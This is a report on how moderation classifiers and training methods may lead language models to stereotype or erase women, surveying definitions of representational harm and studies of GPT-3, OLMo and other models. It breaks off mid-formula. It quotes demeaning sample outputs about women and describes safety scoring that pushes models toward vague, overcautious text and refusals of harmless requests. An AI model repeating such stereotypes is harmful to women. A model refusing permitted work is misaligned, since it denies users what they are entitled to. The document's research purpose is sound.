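# Gender stereotyping in language model text and representational harm to women: the evidence from moderation and generation studies

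## How classifiers and language models work together

A language model is a program that writes text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Developers use these models alongside classifiers, which are programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. A toxicity classifier scores text for rudeness, abuse or hate. A safety classifier checks requests or answers against a list of forbidden content, such as sexual content or violence. Both kinds make mistakes, and they may flag a harmless sentence that mentions a woman but not the same sentence about a man. Developers use classifiers to choose what a model trains on and to judge what it writes, so these errors could lead the model to stereotype women or leave them out. Harm done by how a group is depicted or left out is called representational harm.

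### From collected text to a chatbot

Training begins with an enormous amount of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens for that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Much of the text comes from the open web, some of it through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

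In the first stage, pre-training, the model repeatedly guesses the next token in its training text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which is missing its last word. Early guesses are close to random. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its guesses, so that the words that actually follow become more probable. Researchers track progress with the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text.

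To write a response, a language model takes the user's request, calculates how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. A single story about a nurse named Mary is therefore very little evidence of a stereotype, and researchers have to compare hundreds or thousands of stories. The probabilities also depend on the training text. What a model puts after "she worked as a" depends in part on what followed such words in the text it trained on.

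CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, treats next-word prediction as an incomplete description of most models in use. A model fresh from pre-training continues text, so it may continue a question instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further on example answers, a step that Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call supervised fine-tuning in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*. People then rate or compare the model's answers. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This last step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

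### Scores, thresholds and errors

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw plans to end the service on December 31, 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*), but a decade of research relies on it. A user submits a short text and receives a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines toxic comments as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the people who labelled the training examples followed a looser rule, which counted a comment as toxic if it met either condition.

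To use a classifier's scores to flag text, someone has to choose a threshold above which a text is flagged. A common choice for Perspective is 0.7, and Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often picked such values ad hoc and did not report them in their papers. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, and few real collections have such a high share. A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object to the text, and it does not measure how severe the text is.

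Some safety classifiers score each forbidden category separately, some give a plain yes or no, and some do both. Meta's Llama Guard is itself a language model, and whoever runs it can define forbidden content in its instructions.

In a hypothetical case, a classifier reads 1,000 harmless texts about women and 1,000 harmless texts about men. It flags 60 of the texts about women and 30 of the texts about men. All 90 flags are false positives. The false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, is 6% for texts about women and 3% for texts about men. This gap is a flagging disparity. Researchers can report it as three percentage points or as a factor of two, which sounds much worse.

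There is a further way to put it. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, define the false positive rate for a group $i$ as

$$P[\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0,\ I=i],$$

the probability that the classifier flags a text ($\hat{Y}=1$) when the text is in fact harmless ($Y=0$) and concerns that group. They then divide by the rate for the whole dataset. In the invented case the overall rate is 90 out of 2,000, or 4.5%, so women score 1.33 and men 0.67. The classifier is the same one whose error rate for women was "double" a moment ago, so it pays to check what a published ratio has in its denominator.

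The condition $Y=0$ limits the count to harmless texts. People post a lot of abuse aimed at women, and a perfect classifier would flag it, so counting flags on all text about women would mix correct flags with mistakes. Researchers must therefore decide which texts are harmless. Proebsting and colleagues used human labels for some of their material and age ratings for plot summaries of films and television shows.

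A false negative is a harmful text that the classifier fails to flag. The invented case has none because all its texts are harmless. If the same classifier read 1,000 abusive texts about women and passed 200, those 200 would be false negatives. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 might reduce the false positives from 60 and 30 to 12 and 10, nearly closing the gap, but the classifier would miss more abuse. A measured disparity therefore applies only to a particular classifier, at a particular threshold, on a particular set of texts.

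### Four ways a classifier can affect generated text

Developers use classifiers to choose training data and to steer the model during training. Live services use them to block requests or answers, and evaluators use them to score the finished model.

Training-data filtering is the removal of documents or sentences before a model is trained. Developers usually remove low-quality pages first, then duplicates, then toxic text, according to Wang and colleagues. The cruder tools listed in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) include keyword filters and a blocklist of 4.6 million web addresses for spam and adult content, and the survey warns that such methods can accidentally remove a great deal of text. The pipeline in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) is more careful. Large language models grade a sample of web text on five levels of risk, classifiers that need less computation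 grade the rest, and the developers rewrite some harmful passages with an explanation to preserve the information in them. OpenAI reports that it may use keyword rules and model-based classifiers to keep unlawful material out of GPT-6 Astra's training data, but its public summary includes no thresholds or error rates, either overall or for text about women.

A filter like the invented one could change the mix of texts less than the factor of two suggests. After filtering, 940 texts about women and 970 about men remain, so women's share falls from 50% to about 49.2%. If the 60 removed texts about women are a random assortment, a model trained on the rest would hardly differ. If most of them concern childbirth, sexual assault or breast cancer, the filter has removed a large share of the texts on a few subjects, which an overall rate will not show.

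Steering works through the reward. Developers can train a separate reward model for safety and blend its score with the one for helpfulness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula,

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{helpful}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{safety}},$$

with $\alpha$ typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.7 and the model has two drafts of a scene in which a woman confronts a man who has harassed her. The vivid draft gets 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.60 for safety, which makes 0.74. A vague draft gets 0.70 and 0.90, which makes 0.76, and training pushes the model towards vagueness. Had the safety score of the vivid draft been 0.70, it would have won with 0.77. No text crossed a threshold in this example and no one would have recorded a false positive. A small, steady difference in scores is enough.

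The filter used in a live service can also provide a training signal. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for staying well clear of the filter's borderline. This makes sense if the filter is accurate, but if it gives harmless text about women somewhat higher risk scores, the method would teach the model to avoid that text too. Other techniques, such as DExperts, adjust the probability of each next word while a trained model generates text, without changing the model's parameters.

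Blocking is the most visible use. A classifier reads the user's request or the model's answer, and the service withholds whatever it flags. Proebsting and colleagues describe how OpenAI's moderation service checked the output of models such as GPT-4 before users of the standard web interface saw it. A novelist who asks for a chapter about a woman leaving a violent husband may get nothing, even though the model wrote the chapter. A refusal looks much the same on the screen, but in that case the model itself declines to answer because of its training. OpenAI lists the two as separate layers in its account of preparing Astra for release. Researchers who count unanswered requests from outside the service may be counting blocks, refusals or both.

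Researchers also use classifiers to score language models. They have a model complete thousands of prompts, run the results through a classifier and report how much of the text it flags. In a 2023 interview with Tech Brew, Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw called this the standard way to evaluate toxicity in language models and named Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as users. Practice has since changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", the share of difficult conversations in which the model's response stays within OpenAI's policies, and also measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. OpenAI runs these tests with the system's outer safeguards off, so the figures don't include the effect of blocking.

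Classifier scores affect generated text indirectly, because developers use them to decide whether anything needs fixing. The same text can get a different score after a classifier is retrained, and Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of test prompts, with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, as Hartmann and colleagues recount. The order of a ranking of 37 language models also changed, although the texts being scored were the same.

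Among the 241 papers on Perspective that Hartmann and colleagues collected, 29 used it to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. When the same classifier is used for both, the evaluation misses errors made in the filtering. If a classifier wrongly treats frank writing about women's bodies as toxic, developers who filter with it get a model that avoids such writing, and that model then scores well when the same classifier evaluates it. Hartmann and colleagues infer this loop from the literature and from how the tools fit together. They did not measure its size, and it is fair to ask for an experiment that does.

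### Text about women, by women and for women

Three different questions go by the name of gender bias in this field, and evidence on one often turns up in arguments about another.

Researchers studying text about women, whoever wrote it, need a way to identify that text. Proebsting and colleagues searched several of their datasets for words that refer to a group. When they checked this method against human labels, it was right 95% of the time for women. However, a word search can count a text as being about women because of a single noun. For films, they used outside lists, including one of films in which two named women talk to each other about something other than a man.

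A lawnmower review that a woman posts online is text by a woman. With such text, the worry is that a classifier reacts to how a group writes. For example, Perspective flags African-American English too often, a well-documented problem that concerns the writers' dialect, whatever their topic.

How a model answers women users is a separate question from how it describes women. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) distinguish "first-person" fairness, towards the person in the chat, from "third-person" fairness, towards people whom a system ranks or judges. They gave OpenAI's models the same requests under different user names. Asked "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o-mini told Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants and Anthony about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The final version told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Eloundou and colleagues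 caution against reading much into one pair of answers, and neither answer describes a woman. OpenAI again used a first-person fairness test when it evaluated GPT-5.5 for bias in April 2026. A good result on that test would not show how the model portrays a female engineer in a story.

The categories can overlap in one conversation. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, Lakisha asks a chatbot for a reference letter for Emily, so the answer goes to one woman and describes another. This report covers the description of Emily because it is text about women, regardless of who requests or reads it.

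For unequal flagging of mentions of women to lead to stereotyped text that harms them, classifiers must make more mistakes on harmless text about women than on comparable text about men. Those mistakes must reach the model or its users by at least one of the four routes. The resulting text must be stereotyped or missing something it should contain, not merely bland, and it must harm women. Any of these steps could fail while the others hold. A low toxicity score does not rule out harm, since *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026), which covers 15 models, concludes that safety training can make text less openly toxic without making it less discriminatory.

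## What representational harm means

Whether stereotyped text harms women depends on how harm is defined, and researchers who agree about a text can still disagree about the definition. Their vocabulary dates from a 2017 paper in which Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished two kinds of harm from machine learning. Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, brought the distinction to a larger audience in a keynote called "The Trouble with Bias".

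In the keynote, as quoted by Gizmodo, Crawford said an allocative harm is "when a system allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or ...". Her hypothetical example was a bank whose software keeps rejecting mortgage applications from women. A representational harm occurs when a system reinforces "the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", even if nobody is denied an opportunity or resource.

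A mortgage rejection happens at a specific time, so it is fairly easy to count. Representational harm changes attitudes and beliefs slowly and is harder to track, according to the technology publisher Packt's notes on Crawford's keynote. Crawford also thought that representational harm underlies allocative harm. She cited Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that web searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. Such advertisements link a group with crime, which is a representational harm. If an employer sees one and rejects the applicant because of it, that is also an allocative harm.

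*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) describes the distinction between allocative and representational harm as dominant in machine-learning research since 2017. Its review of 172 sources keeps both terms and adds others, such as quality-of-service harm, which occurs when a system works less well for some groups. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still sorts harms into these three categories.

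### Stereotyping, demeaning, erasure and reification

In 2020, Su Lin Blodgett, Barocas, Hal Daumé III and Wallach reviewed research on bias in language technology and found that researchers often did not make clear why the bias they measured was harmful. Drawing on that work, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that a system does representational harm when it helps to reproduce a harmful social hierarchy by casting some groups as inferior and confining them to subordinate positions. The harm is to the group's standing, so harm to women as a group affects all women, including those who have never used the system.

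Katzman and colleagues studied image tagging, in which software attaches words to pictures, and found four ways it can cause representational harm. Although tags are very short texts, most of the examples also apply to longer ones.

Stereotyping means attributing traits or roles to people because they belong to a group. Some image taggers wrongly label female doctors "nurse", and some describe women on snowboards as men. Tags can also stereotype when each one is accurate. Some systems tend to tag men with their professions and women with their looks, which presents work as what matters about men and appearance as what matters about women.

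Demeaning a group means suggesting that its members deserve less respect. Most of the examples here concern race and religion, though Katzman and colleagues also mention pornographic images that demean women. Text that advises husbands on disciplining their wives like children would also be demeaning.

Erasure is the absence of a group, or of matters that concern it, where one would expect them. If an image tagger describes a march of women suffragists as "people", "walking" and "street", the tags are accurate but leave out why the women were marching and the injustice they suffered as women.

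Reification means treating a social group as natural and fixed, with clear boundaries. A program that sorts faces into male and female assumes that gender is visible and that there are only two genders. If it relies on hair length, it makes long hair part of the definition of a woman.

Preventing one of these harms can cause another. Deleting every tag that names a gender prevents reification, but the suffragists are then tagged only as people again. Filters have the same problem. Katzman and colleagues recount that Tumblr's ban on "adult content" also removed posts from queer and sex-positive communities.

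### Harm in the text and harm in the world

In *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) treat representational harm as a property of the text. It occurs when a text depicts someone in a "negative, stereotypical, denigrating, or unfair" way because of their identity, so a reader can check for it without knowing anything about the text's audience. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (2023) locates the harm in the model, and defines it as a systematic association of marginalised groups with negative perceptions and stereotypes. Women are one of the study's 12 target groups.

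Rauh and colleagues distinguish "instance" harm, which a single output can do, from "distributional" harm, which appears only across many outputs. They point out that "He was a doctor" is harmless, but a model that makes doctors male far more often than any other gender may do harm in the aggregate. Of the 17 sets of tests they examined, only four tested for harm in single outputs.

In Barocas and colleagues' earlier account, as Katzman and colleagues restate it, harm arises when a system's outputs affect what people believe about a group, and thereby the group's standing in society. On this view a stereotyped sentence can cause harm but might not. Rauh and colleagues disagree with this less than they seem to, because they also define harm in general as a real-world effect that a test is meant to approximate. Their definition of representational harm is perhaps best read as a practical substitute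 for effects that nobody has measured.

Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, define representational harm as a change in how people think or feel that may go on to hurt someone. They surveyed existing definitions and found that nearly all pointed to observable conduct, such as discrimination, demeaning language or violence. They call these definitions behaviourist, referring to the behaviour of people rather than of models. In their view, such conduct is only a symptom of the harm. Their example is a loan applicant whom an algorithm classes as a credit risk. Even if the applicant gets the loan, they may come away with a lower opinion of themselves.

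Chien and Danks applied the idea to a real conversation in which a user asked ChatGPT about famous soccer stars. The answer listed men, beginning with Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo and Neymar. A girl who reads it may conclude that she has little chance of a career in the sport, and a boy may come to think of soccer as male. Neither effect is certain, because readers bring their own experience and judgment to a text. This is one reason Chien and Danks object to definitions that link exposure directly to behaviour. They present these effects as questions to investigate and did not test any readers.

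### The speech-act account

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, try to connect the text with its effects. They start from the philosopher J. L. Austin's argument that people do things by saying things. The usual example is "Can you pass the salt?" Saying those words in that order is the locutionary act. The request the speaker makes by saying them is the illocutionary act, and the illocutionary effect is that the hearer now has a request to answer. Whatever happens next in the world is a perlocutionary effect. For example, the hearer may pass the salt, or pass the pepper instead.

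Corvi and colleagues discuss the sentence "Women are terrible at math". If a model writes it, the locutionary act is producing those five words, and the illocutionary act is describing women stereotypically. The sentence treats women as all alike and as different from men. It also makes being bad at math a mark of being a proper woman, which Corvi and colleagues call "authenticity". The illocutionary effect is that women have been stereotyped. So far the analysis concerns only what the system does, and a trained reader can carry it out from the text alone.

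The harm lies in the perlocutionary effect, which is the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. Corvi and colleagues define a hierarchy as an arrangement that gives some people or groups more power, status, resources and opportunities than others. In a just world, gender would not affect who gets these things. "Women are terrible at math" helps keep the hierarchy in place by providing a justification for giving women less. The account therefore locates the harm in entrenchment rather than in rude wording, since a polite sentence can entrench a hierarchy just as well.

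Besides offering a reason for a hierarchy, a sentence can assert that the hierarchy is right, urge people to act on it, or deny that some group in it exists. All of these require bringing the hierarchy to mind, which Corvi and colleagues call activating it, but activation alone does no harm. Their example is a statement that gay people may experience discrimination, and "Women may experience discrimination at work" is a parallel case. The distinction matters for moderation because a toxicity classifier that reacts to the word "women" is reacting to activation rather than harm.

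Corvi and colleagues use the same framework to define the other subtypes. A demeaning act lowers a group's status by setting it apart, without treating the trait in question as a mark of real membership in the group. "Keep your daughters locked up!" demeans young women by recommending that people treat them like children or animals. An erasing act ignores differences that matter, as in "Women shouldn't get special treatment just because they're pregnant", a filled-in version of one of the taxonomy's templates. Corvi and colleagues drop reification as a separate subtype because they regard it as an effect of the other three.

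FairPrism, an earlier dataset of 5,000 human-labeled prompts and AI-generated responses, treats "Sally is terrible at math" as a milder case of stereotyping. Corvi and colleagues disagree because nothing in the sentence connects Sally's ability with her sex, and she may just be bad at math. In their account, the sentence harms Sally at most, not women as a group.

That is sensible for a single sentence, but it makes the account awkward to apply to stories. A model can make every nurse a woman and every surgeon a man without ever writing a general statement about either sex. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework deals with particular acts, not distributions, and would need some adaptation. Rauh and colleagues' concept of distributional harm is more useful for stories.

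### Hard cases

Suppose a safety classifier blocks "Women are terrible at math" before anyone sees it. The sentence fits Rauh and colleagues' definition of representational harm as soon as it exists. They add that a stereotype can hurt a group whose members never read it, although that seems to assume that somebody else does. On Chien and Danks's account, the sentence does no harm because it hasn't changed anyone's thoughts or feelings. Corvi and colleagues give grounds for both answers. They say that entrenchment occurs when the system generates the output. But because they deny that a program has intentions, they also say that the meaning of its output depends on "uptake", the interpretation by a human hearer, and a blocked sentence has no hearer. It is more plausible to call such a sentence a risk of harm than a harm. The same is true of most of the text studied in this field, because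 researchers generate thousands of stories that a program scores and no person reads.

The definitions divide differently over accurate statements about averages, such as "Women earn less than men on average". Chien and Danks hold that an unflattering association can be permissible when it describes the world correctly. Their example is the link between less education and lower creditworthiness, which could help governments design better policy. Removing it could lead lenders to approve loans without the right support. On the speech-act account, the sentence about pay is also harmless, since it does not treat all women as alike. Adding "because they are less ambitious" would make it harmful, because the sentence would then justify the gap.

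A set of descriptions can stereotype women even when every statement in it is true. A model might mention the children of every female scientist it describes and never mention those of the men, and get every child's name right. Katzman and colleagues' point about professions and looks applies here. The stereotype lies in which facts the model includes, so checking the statements one at a time will not reveal it.

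Stereotypes can be flattering, as in "Women are natural carers". Some definitions of stereotyping concentrate on negative sentiment and would exclude this sentence. Corvi and colleagues deliberately include flattering stereotypes, and cite research on "benevolent sexism", in which praise for women goes with a restricted idea of what they are for. Rauh and colleagues' definition also covers the sentence, because it lists "stereotypical" separately from "negative". Chien and Danks mention the stress and low self-esteem that "model minority" stereotypes can cause in the people they flatter. There is a good case for including such sentences, but a toxicity classifier will rarely flag them because they contain nothing rude.

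Contempt for men is harder to classify. If a model writes that men are pigs, the text denigrates people because of their identity, which is enough for Rauh and colleagues to count it as representational harm. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* excludes the case because men are not among its marginalised groups. For Corvi and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the sentence entrenches a harmful hierarchy. "A man who stays home with his children is not a real man" demeans some men and also reinforces the arrangement in which childcare is women's work. "Men are pigs" does not so clearly support any arrangement that disadvantages men, though this is debatable. Chien and Danks can avoid that debate by asking how the text affects readers. They note that male nurses face doubts about their competence and masculinity, which may put other men off the job.

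Comparing how often a classifier flags insults to women and insults to men assumes that the two are equivalent. Someone who defines representational harm in terms of social hierarchy may reject that assumption, and could want the classifier to be stricter about one than the other. Nobody on either side argues that a classifier should flag harmless text.

Finally, a model might write a guide to women's health after fifty that leaves out menopause but contains no stereotyped, demeaning or false sentence. The speech-act account has trouble with this case because there is no act to classify, which is why Corvi and colleagues say erasure is especially hard to identify. Katzman and colleagues' account handles it better because it includes the failure to mention things closely tied to a group's identity. But whether an omission counts depends on what the guide is expected to cover, and a 200-word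 guide has to leave out most topics. To show erasure, a researcher would need many guides and a defensible standard for what belongs in them, such as what doctors include or what the same model includes for men.

### What remains when the worst associations are gone

Developers can train a model not to write that women are bad at mathematics. *Do language models have an issue with gender?* (Hafner, 2025) argues that such fixes, including stopping a model from calling women "dumb" or "too emotional", are superficial. The essay summarises a longer study, *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025).

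Their argument draws on the philosopher Judith Butler. On this view, language attaches good or bad traits to women and also defines who counts as a woman. A text that ties womanhood to the ability to conceive excludes transgender women and also harms other women who cannot or do not want to become pregnant. The usual methods for removing bias do not address such definitions, and some build them in. In a well-known early method, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the link between "woman" and "homemaker" from a model's representation of words but deliberately kept the link between "she" and ovarian cancer.

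Hafner and colleagues tested 16 openly available models, from small versions of Google's T5 to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with about 70 billion parameters. They gave each model openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and measured the probability it assigned to "a man", "a woman", "nonbinary" and other endings. Every model favoured the conventional pairings of sex and gender, and larger models tended to favour them more strongly (rank correlation 0.89). Several models gave "genderqueer" a lower probability than a typical noun from a random set that included "courthouse".

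The study also looked at illness. For each of 110 illnesses $i$, Hafner and colleagues calculated

$$\log P(i \mid \text{"The person who is a woman has"}) - \log P(i \mid \text{"The person who is a man has"}),$$

which is positive when the model considers the illness more likely for the woman. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two older families of models, mental illnesses had higher values than physical ones, which echoes the old habit of putting women's physical complaints down to their minds. T5, Llama and Mixtral did not show this pattern for women. For transgender and nonbinary people the tilt towards mental illness was consistent across models.

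Most people with high testosterone are men, and a sceptic could argue that a model trained to predict text should reflect this, with larger models doing so more confidently. This objection again appeals to an accurate average, and it has some force against the size result. But averages can mislead in individual cases. A woman with polycystic ovary syndrome may have raised testosterone, and a chatbot that infers her sex from her hormones could misunderstand a medical question. Hafner and colleagues raise the danger of misdiagnosis but did not test for it.

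The researchers also did not compare a model before and after its stereotypes were removed, which would directly test whether removal is superficial. They rely instead on other work, including a study by Hofmann and colleagues in which efforts to reduce openly racist stereotypes worsened covert prejudice against a dialect. None of the 16 models is current. The experiment does establish that a model can encode a narrow idea of what a woman is without writing anything insulting about women, so a test for insults will not detect it.

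### Measuring an effect on society

If representational harm is an effect on society, nobody can find it by reading a model's outputs. Corvi and colleagues accept this for one effect on Blodgett's list, a reduced ability to take part in public debate, which they say calls for studies of human behaviour over time. The entrenchment of a hierarchy is not obviously easier to observe.

Corvi and colleagues' framework suggests a reply, which is that annotators can count the acts that stereotype, demean or erase, and a theory can connect those acts with entrenchment. Harms can reasonably be measured through their causes. A health agency can learn a lot from cigarette sales without following each smoker, because other studies have connected smoking with disease. The comparison is weaker for stereotyping because, in Corvi and colleagues' account, the link between a stereotyped sentence and a more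 entrenched hierarchy rests mostly on theory from linguistics and anthropology.

They could avoid the difficulty by making the connection true by definition, and they sometimes come close, as when they write that reproducing a representation of a harmful hierarchy entrenches it. Counting sentences would then be enough to show entrenchment. But "entrenchment" would no longer mean that anything had changed for women, and the account would be close to Rauh and colleagues' definition, with more terminology. It seems better to treat entrenchment as a real effect and admit that counts of outputs are indirect evidence for it.

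Representational harm is difficult to measure. Katzman and colleagues sorted existing measurements into five families and found that each family could be used for any of their four subtypes of harm, so a published score does not show which subtype it was meant to measure. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* reports interviews with 12 people whose job is to evaluate systems built on language models. They often could not use the public measurement tools, in some cases because the tools did not meaningfully measure what they wanted to know.

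Chien and Danks would look for the harm in readers' psychological states. Psychologists already have questionnaires for some of these, such as a four-item scale for how competent people feel, and a service could ask the questions before and after a conversation. But users would tire of surveys, and those who answered might not be typical, so Chien and Danks expect that researchers will often have to rely on changes in behaviour instead. This is consistent with their view of harm, because they would treat behaviour as evidence of a changed mind and not as the harm itself.

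### Evidence that stereotyped text affects readers

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people made more stereotyped judgments after interacting with a biased AI system than before. These results are good evidence that biased output can affect people, but weaker evidence that it affects women's standing in society. To affect their standing, the change in judgment would have to last beyond the experiment and occur with the mild stereotypes of ordinary generated text as well as with a plainly biased system.

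Kim and colleagues studied people who are targets of a stereotype. They recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of universities in Seoul. In sessions lasting 120 to 150 minutes in all, the participants tried to get language models to produce prejudiced statements about people like them, and completed psychological questionnaires before and afterwards. They experienced stress and negative thoughts about their group, but also a greater sense of agency, because they felt they were protecting others.

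This is thin evidence that everyday text harms women. The sample was small and the stereotype was not about gender. The participants were also looking for offensive output, which differs from coming across it in a story, and the work itself was demanding. The researchers excluded seven volunteers whose answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma, so the results may understate the effect on the most vulnerable people. The researchers did not examine whether anyone else came to think worse of regional graduates.

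Older research in psychology suggests how text might do harm. People tend to find a statement more believable when they have encountered it before, so Chien and Danks worry about chatbots repeating stereotypes. Kim and colleagues point to stereotype threat, the finding that women do worse on a mathematics test after being reminded of the stereotype that women are bad at mathematics. Psychologists have since disputed how large and reliable that effect is, and the original experiments did not involve AI.

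The effect on any one reader may be tiny. Chien and Danks observe that a slight drop in one person's likelihood of applying for a job might not call for action, while the same drop across a whole group could change who gets hired. Detecting such effects could mean following people for years or even decades, and tracing them to particular conversations with a chatbot would be hard.

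## What studies of generated text found about women

Some studies of generated text count demeaning content, some count the traits and roles associated with each gender, and others count how many characters are women. These counts can support different conclusions about the same model. A model might write nothing demeaning about women and make most of its characters female, but still describe nearly all of those women as caring. Several studies of models released since 2023 report roughly this pattern, with some large exceptions.

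Researchers use toxicity classifiers or software that sorts texts by topic to find demeaning content. They study traits by comparing the words in texts about women with those in texts about men, or by having a second language model compare the texts in pairs. They count the women and men in the texts mostly by pronouns and first names.

### Sexualized violence in GPT-3's completions

The worst results come from old models. Wyer and Black (2025), in *Algorithmic bias: sexualized violence against women in GPT-3 models*, gave three OpenAI models five sentence openings about women ("Women can", "Women cannot", "Women should", "Women should not" and "Why are women so") and the same five about "men" and "people". They tested the original GPT-3 in February 2021, an instruction-trained version in January 2022, and GPT-3.5 in April 2022. Each model completed each of the 15 openings 2,000 times, for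 a total of 90,000 completions of up to 100 tokens each.

Software then grouped completions with similar meanings and listed the typical words of each group. For women, the largest group was about rape and other sexualized violence, and the next largest was about abortion. Together they made up 24% of the completions in the 15 largest groups. For men, the two largest groups were about God and superheroes and made up 56%, and the next were about urinating, drinking beer and Viagra. Completions about "people" were mostly about rudeness, and violence was not among their topics. One completion that Wyer and Black drew at random from the top group for women began "Why are women so arrogant about being raped?" and then suggested that rape was extremely rare.

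However, the completions were grouped by topic, not attitude, so the 24% does not show how much of the text was demeaning. "Women should not be blamed for being raped" would probably fall in the same group as the completion just quoted. Wyer and Black also ran a toxicity classifier, Detoxify, and found that toxic completions about women increased over the three rounds while those about men decreased. If Detoxify overestimates the toxicity of text about women, that error explains part of the gap, although a constant error would not explain why the gap grew. "Men" is also not an exact counterpart of "women", because in older and religious English it often means people in general. This may be one reason God appeared so often.

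The advantage of such stems is that they differ by one word, so a consistent difference between the completions must come from that word. But they also encourage generalisations, since almost any way of finishing "Why are women so" is a claim about all women, and people who begin a sentence like that online are often complaining. Few users ask a chatbot to finish such a sentence. They ask for a letter or a story, which the model's later training has prepared it to write. The experiment is good evidence of what GPT-3 learned from the web, but it provides little evidence of how often a user in 2022 would have met this material, and none about chatbots in late 2026. A study that follows OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-5, discussed in a later section, is more useful for assessing those chatbots.

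### Regard

In 2019 Emily Sheng and colleagues proposed a measure called regard, which scores how favourably a text presents the person it mentions, rather than the text's general tone. It was proposed for cases such as "She was delighted to spend her life ironing his shirts", which would pass tests for toxicity and negative tone. They had models complete openings such as "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", and trained a classifier to score the results.

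Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, used a version of that classifier on stories about workers. For each sentence, the classifier estimates the probability that the regard is positive, negative, neutral or something else. The researchers average these probabilities over all the sentences in a story $r$ and subtract:

$$\text{Reg}(r) = \bar{\rho}_{\text{positive}}(r) - \bar{\rho}_{\text{negative}}(r).$$

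The result lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a story has two sentences. The first gets 0.7 for positive and 0.1 for negative, and the second gets 0.2 and 0.4. The averages are 0.45 and 0.25, so the story's regard is 0.20.

The stories came from OLMo 3, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and a copy of the model after each stage of training. Gadhia and colleagues used a small version, with 7 billion parameters, to generate 19,200 stories about workers in 15 occupations. For half of the stories, the request stated whether the worker was a man or a woman. After pre-training alone, the model's stories showed slightly higher regard for women than for men with the same job and education, by 0.20 standard deviations. Later training lowered regard for both, but less for women.

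Women scored slightly higher than men on this measure. Occupation mattered about ten times as much as gender, with 2.15 standard deviations between the highest-scoring occupation, teacher, and the lowest, mechanic. Nurses also scored high, so a model that made every nurse a woman and every mechanic a man would score high on regard for women because it stereotyped them. Regard scores in general can mislead in this way. Gadhia and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing women and men within each occupation. Regard scores can detect some contempt that a toxicity classifier misses, but they usually miss flattering stereotypes.

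### Traits and roles

A model can also portray the members of a group as all alike. Gadhia and colleagues measured how much the stories about one kind of worker differed from each other in content. After pre-training, stories about women were slightly more varied than stories about men. The later stages of training made the stories about men more varied by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women the gain was 0.27 after supervised fine-tuning, and after the two stages that followed it was too small to distinguish from zero. The stories about men therefore ended up more varied, though the measure does not show what the women in the stories had in common.

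In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 for biographies and character sketches of people in 63 occupations without mentioning gender. They inferred gender from pronouns and titles, then looked for words that were significantly more common for one gender than the other in the same job. Words about care, empathy, nurturing and the environment were mostly associated with women, as were words about appearance. The sports mentioned also differed by gender, with yoga typical of women. Contrary to the stereotype, words about family were more typical of men.

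Mickel and colleagues then checked whether the women a model introduces of its own accord resemble the women it writes on request. They asked for "a woman" or "a man" in each occupation and collected the typical words again. Let $S$ be the words typical of women (or of men) when the request leaves gender open, and let $W$ and $M$ be the words typical of women and men when the request specifies it. The score is

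$$\Delta(S) = d(S, W) - d(S, M),$$

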